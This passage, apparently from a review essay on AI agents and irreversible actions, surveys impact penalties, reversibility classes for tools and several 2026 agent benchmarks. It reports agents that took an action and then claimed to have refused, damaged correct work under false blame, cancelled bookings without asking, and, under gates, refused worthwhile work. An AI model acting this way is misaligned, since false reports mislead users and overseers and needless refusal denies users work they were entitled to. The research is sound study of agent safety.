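| True probabilities, and the person will say which object they want | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| True probabilities, but the agent will have to guess | 0.275 | 0 |

With equal weights, the agent takes route A and breaks the object the person is most likely to want. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in the 2018 paper that developers could learn a weight for each state from human feedback. Unequal probabilities Fᵢ would have the same effect in the future-task method. Turner and colleagues suggested using tasks the agent has already learned, such as handling vases or cleaning. To match the economics, a weight should combine how likely people are to want something with how much it would be worth. Something like the wild relative of corn would then count heavily even if nobody is likely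 to need it.

Weights would correct the first row but would not distinguish the second from the third. If the person never says what they want, the agent's best guess is the 40 per cent object, and it loses nothing by breaking the five unlikely ones. None of the three penalties includes the chance that anyone will learn more. Attainable utility preservation comes closest, since it assumes that designers will correct the reward function. Turner and colleagues say λ loosely expresses how wrong the designers think that function might be, but λ does not depend on when a correction will come or whether the agent will still be able to follow it.

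The penalties also measure what the agent can reach rather than what people can reach. An agent could therefore lock everyone else out of the storeroom without being penalized, as long as it could still reach every object itself.

### Classifying what tools do

Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing all pairs of states, which is impossible for an agent with access to a company's email and databases. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) instead classify each action by what recovering from it would require. They rated 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

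| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then tell the user | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or outside process, or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
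| R4, irreversible | Nothing would be enough | Never act without explicit permission | 115 |

An action is R1 only if someone saved the whole earlier state, the agent can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A sent message belongs in R4 even if the agent can delete it, because the recipient may have read it. A refund that leaves a small fee could be R2.

An action's class depends on the circumstances as well as on the tool. When a browser's built-in restore feature reopened a closed tab, unsaved text in a plain form came back in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not Safari. Undoing an action can also destroy what other people have done since, as it could with the sushi. When a colleague had edited a file after the agent, restoring the agent's saved copy erased the colleague's work in all eight tests. Merging the versions preserved that work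 if the two edits were in different paragraphs.

The labels are still provisional. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with AI help. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft labels, and most of the rest put the tool in a less reversible class.

A developer can use such labels to block actions. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse a proposed tool call. It scores the sequence from 0 to 1 by its weakest step and vetoes the call if the score is below 0.8. They tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The gate improved average task reward in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, but gpt-oss-120B's average reward on shop tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

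Task reward doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented, but the theory would predict a loss of useful work. A veto blocks every irreversible action, including the many that are worth taking immediately. Asking the user first would often be better than refusing.

### Do agents know when to hold back?

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether agents can tell when they should not act. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other task differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, such as a missing instruction, a failed tool or conflicting records. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

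Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 59.5 per cent of pairs, and GPT-4o did worst, passing 33 per cent. On average, the models went ahead with 81 per cent of the tasks they should do and held back on 59 per cent of the others. All the models date from May 2026 or earlier.

In 115 runs (2.6 per cent of those where the agent should have held back), the agent took the action and then claimed to have refused. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in roughly one in ten such runs on tasks that involved changing something. A user who believes the claim may not try to repair the damage while that is still possible. In a related failure, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

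In 74 per cent of the failures where the warning sign appeared during the task, the agent had already seen it in a tool's output but carried on.

The models were also no more careful when a task involved making a change. They held back correctly on 58.5 per cent of those tasks and 61.8 per cent of tasks that involved only a request for information. This comparison is weak evidence about irreversibility, because the two groups contain different tasks and some changes are easy to undo. The benchmark also gives equal credit for refusing and for asking a question, although only by asking can the agent learn something and then act on it.

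### Agents that face false accusations

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which waiting should be easy. In each of 365 tasks, the agent starts with correct work that it has inherited or just finished and checked. A false claim that this work caused a later problem then appears in a message, a file or some other part of the agent's working environment. The agent can find evidence that supports the work, but the facts needed to settle the matter are on a system it can't reach. It should leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

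Across 14 models, the share of runs in which agents damaged correct work ranged from 12.5 per cent (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60 per cent (MiniMax M2.7). In one task, an infrastructure manager wrongly blamed a website's security certificate setting for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that no replacement was available but deleted the setting anyway, which took the site's secure connection offline. Weaker models mostly accepted that the work was at fault before making the damaging change. Stronger models did less damage overall, but a larger share of it came after they had found and cited evidence that the work was correct.

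The researchers then tried three interventions on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3, using four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools). The harm in the last column is the average share of later events that failed, such as connections to the website.

| Intervention | Runs in which the agent damaged correct work | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 34.4% |
| Written rule requiring new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work | 13.2% | 11.4% |
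| Gate that holds irreversible actions until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms again | 11.9% | 9.6% |
| The same gate, active only when the agent seems to be accepting false blame or ignoring evidence | 10.8% | 8.9% |

The gate before irreversible actions reduced over-correction, meaning damage to correct work, by about 72 per cent. The gates prevented more damage than the written rule did, though the rule did more to stop agents from accepting blame. In effect, a gate makes the agent wait even when it sees no reason to.

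Every accusation in the test was false, so a gate that blocked all changes would have scored perfectly. Real complaints are often justified, and delaying a needed repair does harm. Suppose an agent without a gate always obeys, and wrongly undoing good work does ten times as much harm as delaying a needed repair. A gate that always correctly identifies which complaints are justified is then worthwhile unless more than ten in eleven are. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the gate is worthwhile only when most complaints are wrong.

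### Ambiguous requests and actions that users can undo

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how much an agent could see before it acted. In one of their 16 task types, a user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and two reservations match. The table shows how often agents cancelled a reservation, or took the equivalent action in the other tasks, without asking. The first row is a control with only one match.

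| What the search returns | 36 earlier models, average | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| One match and a note that there may be others | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| One match and a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

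Whenever the search counted the second reservation, the three newest models looked it up and then cancelled neither. Without any sign of a second match, they acted as if there were a single reservation. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent can do better if nothing it can look up distinguishes one match from two, since it will then act before asking a question equally often in both cases. Developers therefore have to improve the search tool as well as the agent.

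To compare reversible and irreversible actions, the researchers also tested 13 of the earlier models with the action tool described as reversible instead of permanent, and added a tool for restoring the record. Models that had held back now acted more often. Four models acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the request named a clear record first and an ambiguous one second. Three acted 29 to 38 points more often when the only sign that the search tool returned just the first match was in the tool's description.

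The theory predicts this direction, because being able to undo an action removes a reason to wait. But somebody has to notice a mistake before it can be undone. Of the 12 models that acted after seeing a count of two, 11 told the user about the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted. Suppose a wrong cancellation costs 10 and reversing it costs 1. An agent that picks one of two equally likely reservations then loses 0.5 on average if it tells the user, and 5 if nobody finds out. Some models also disclosed the problem too late to help. When the action was permanent, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in 63 per cent of the runs in which it had already acted.

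### Why caution doesn't reveal what an agent values

These tests help people decide whether to deploy an agent by measuring what it does with particular tools and instructions, but they don't show why it holds back. It might have estimated what an answer from the user would be worth, or it might have learned in training to ask before deleting anything. Instructions also affect how often agents act. In the reservation test, the researchers added two sentences telling agents to act only within what the user's words authorise, and to report back and ask if the description fits more than one record. This cut the earlier models' rate of acting after a count of two matching records from 54 to 9 per cent. Seven of the 36 models became selective, but 16 hardly acted even when only one record matched.

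A better test would vary both whether the action is reversible and whether useful news is coming. Suppose acting now is better than never acting, delay does a little harm, and news could change the decision. An agent that values keeping its options open because of what it may learn should then behave as follows.

| | The user can answer a question | No more information will come |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible action | Ask and wait | Act now |
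| Action that can be undone at no cost | Act now, and correct it if the answer requires it | Act now |

An agent following a rule against unconfirmed irreversible actions would also ask and wait in the top left cell, but it would hold back in the top right cell, where waiting achieves nothing. The reservation study varied reversibility in its tests of 13 older models, but none of these studies varied whether the agent would get an answer while keeping the rest of the task the same.

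Even an agent that matched the whole table might be protecting someone else's options rather than its own. If an agent cancels the wrong flight, the user loses the seat. To find out whether an agent values its own options, researchers would have to give it a choice that affects its own later options but not the user's.
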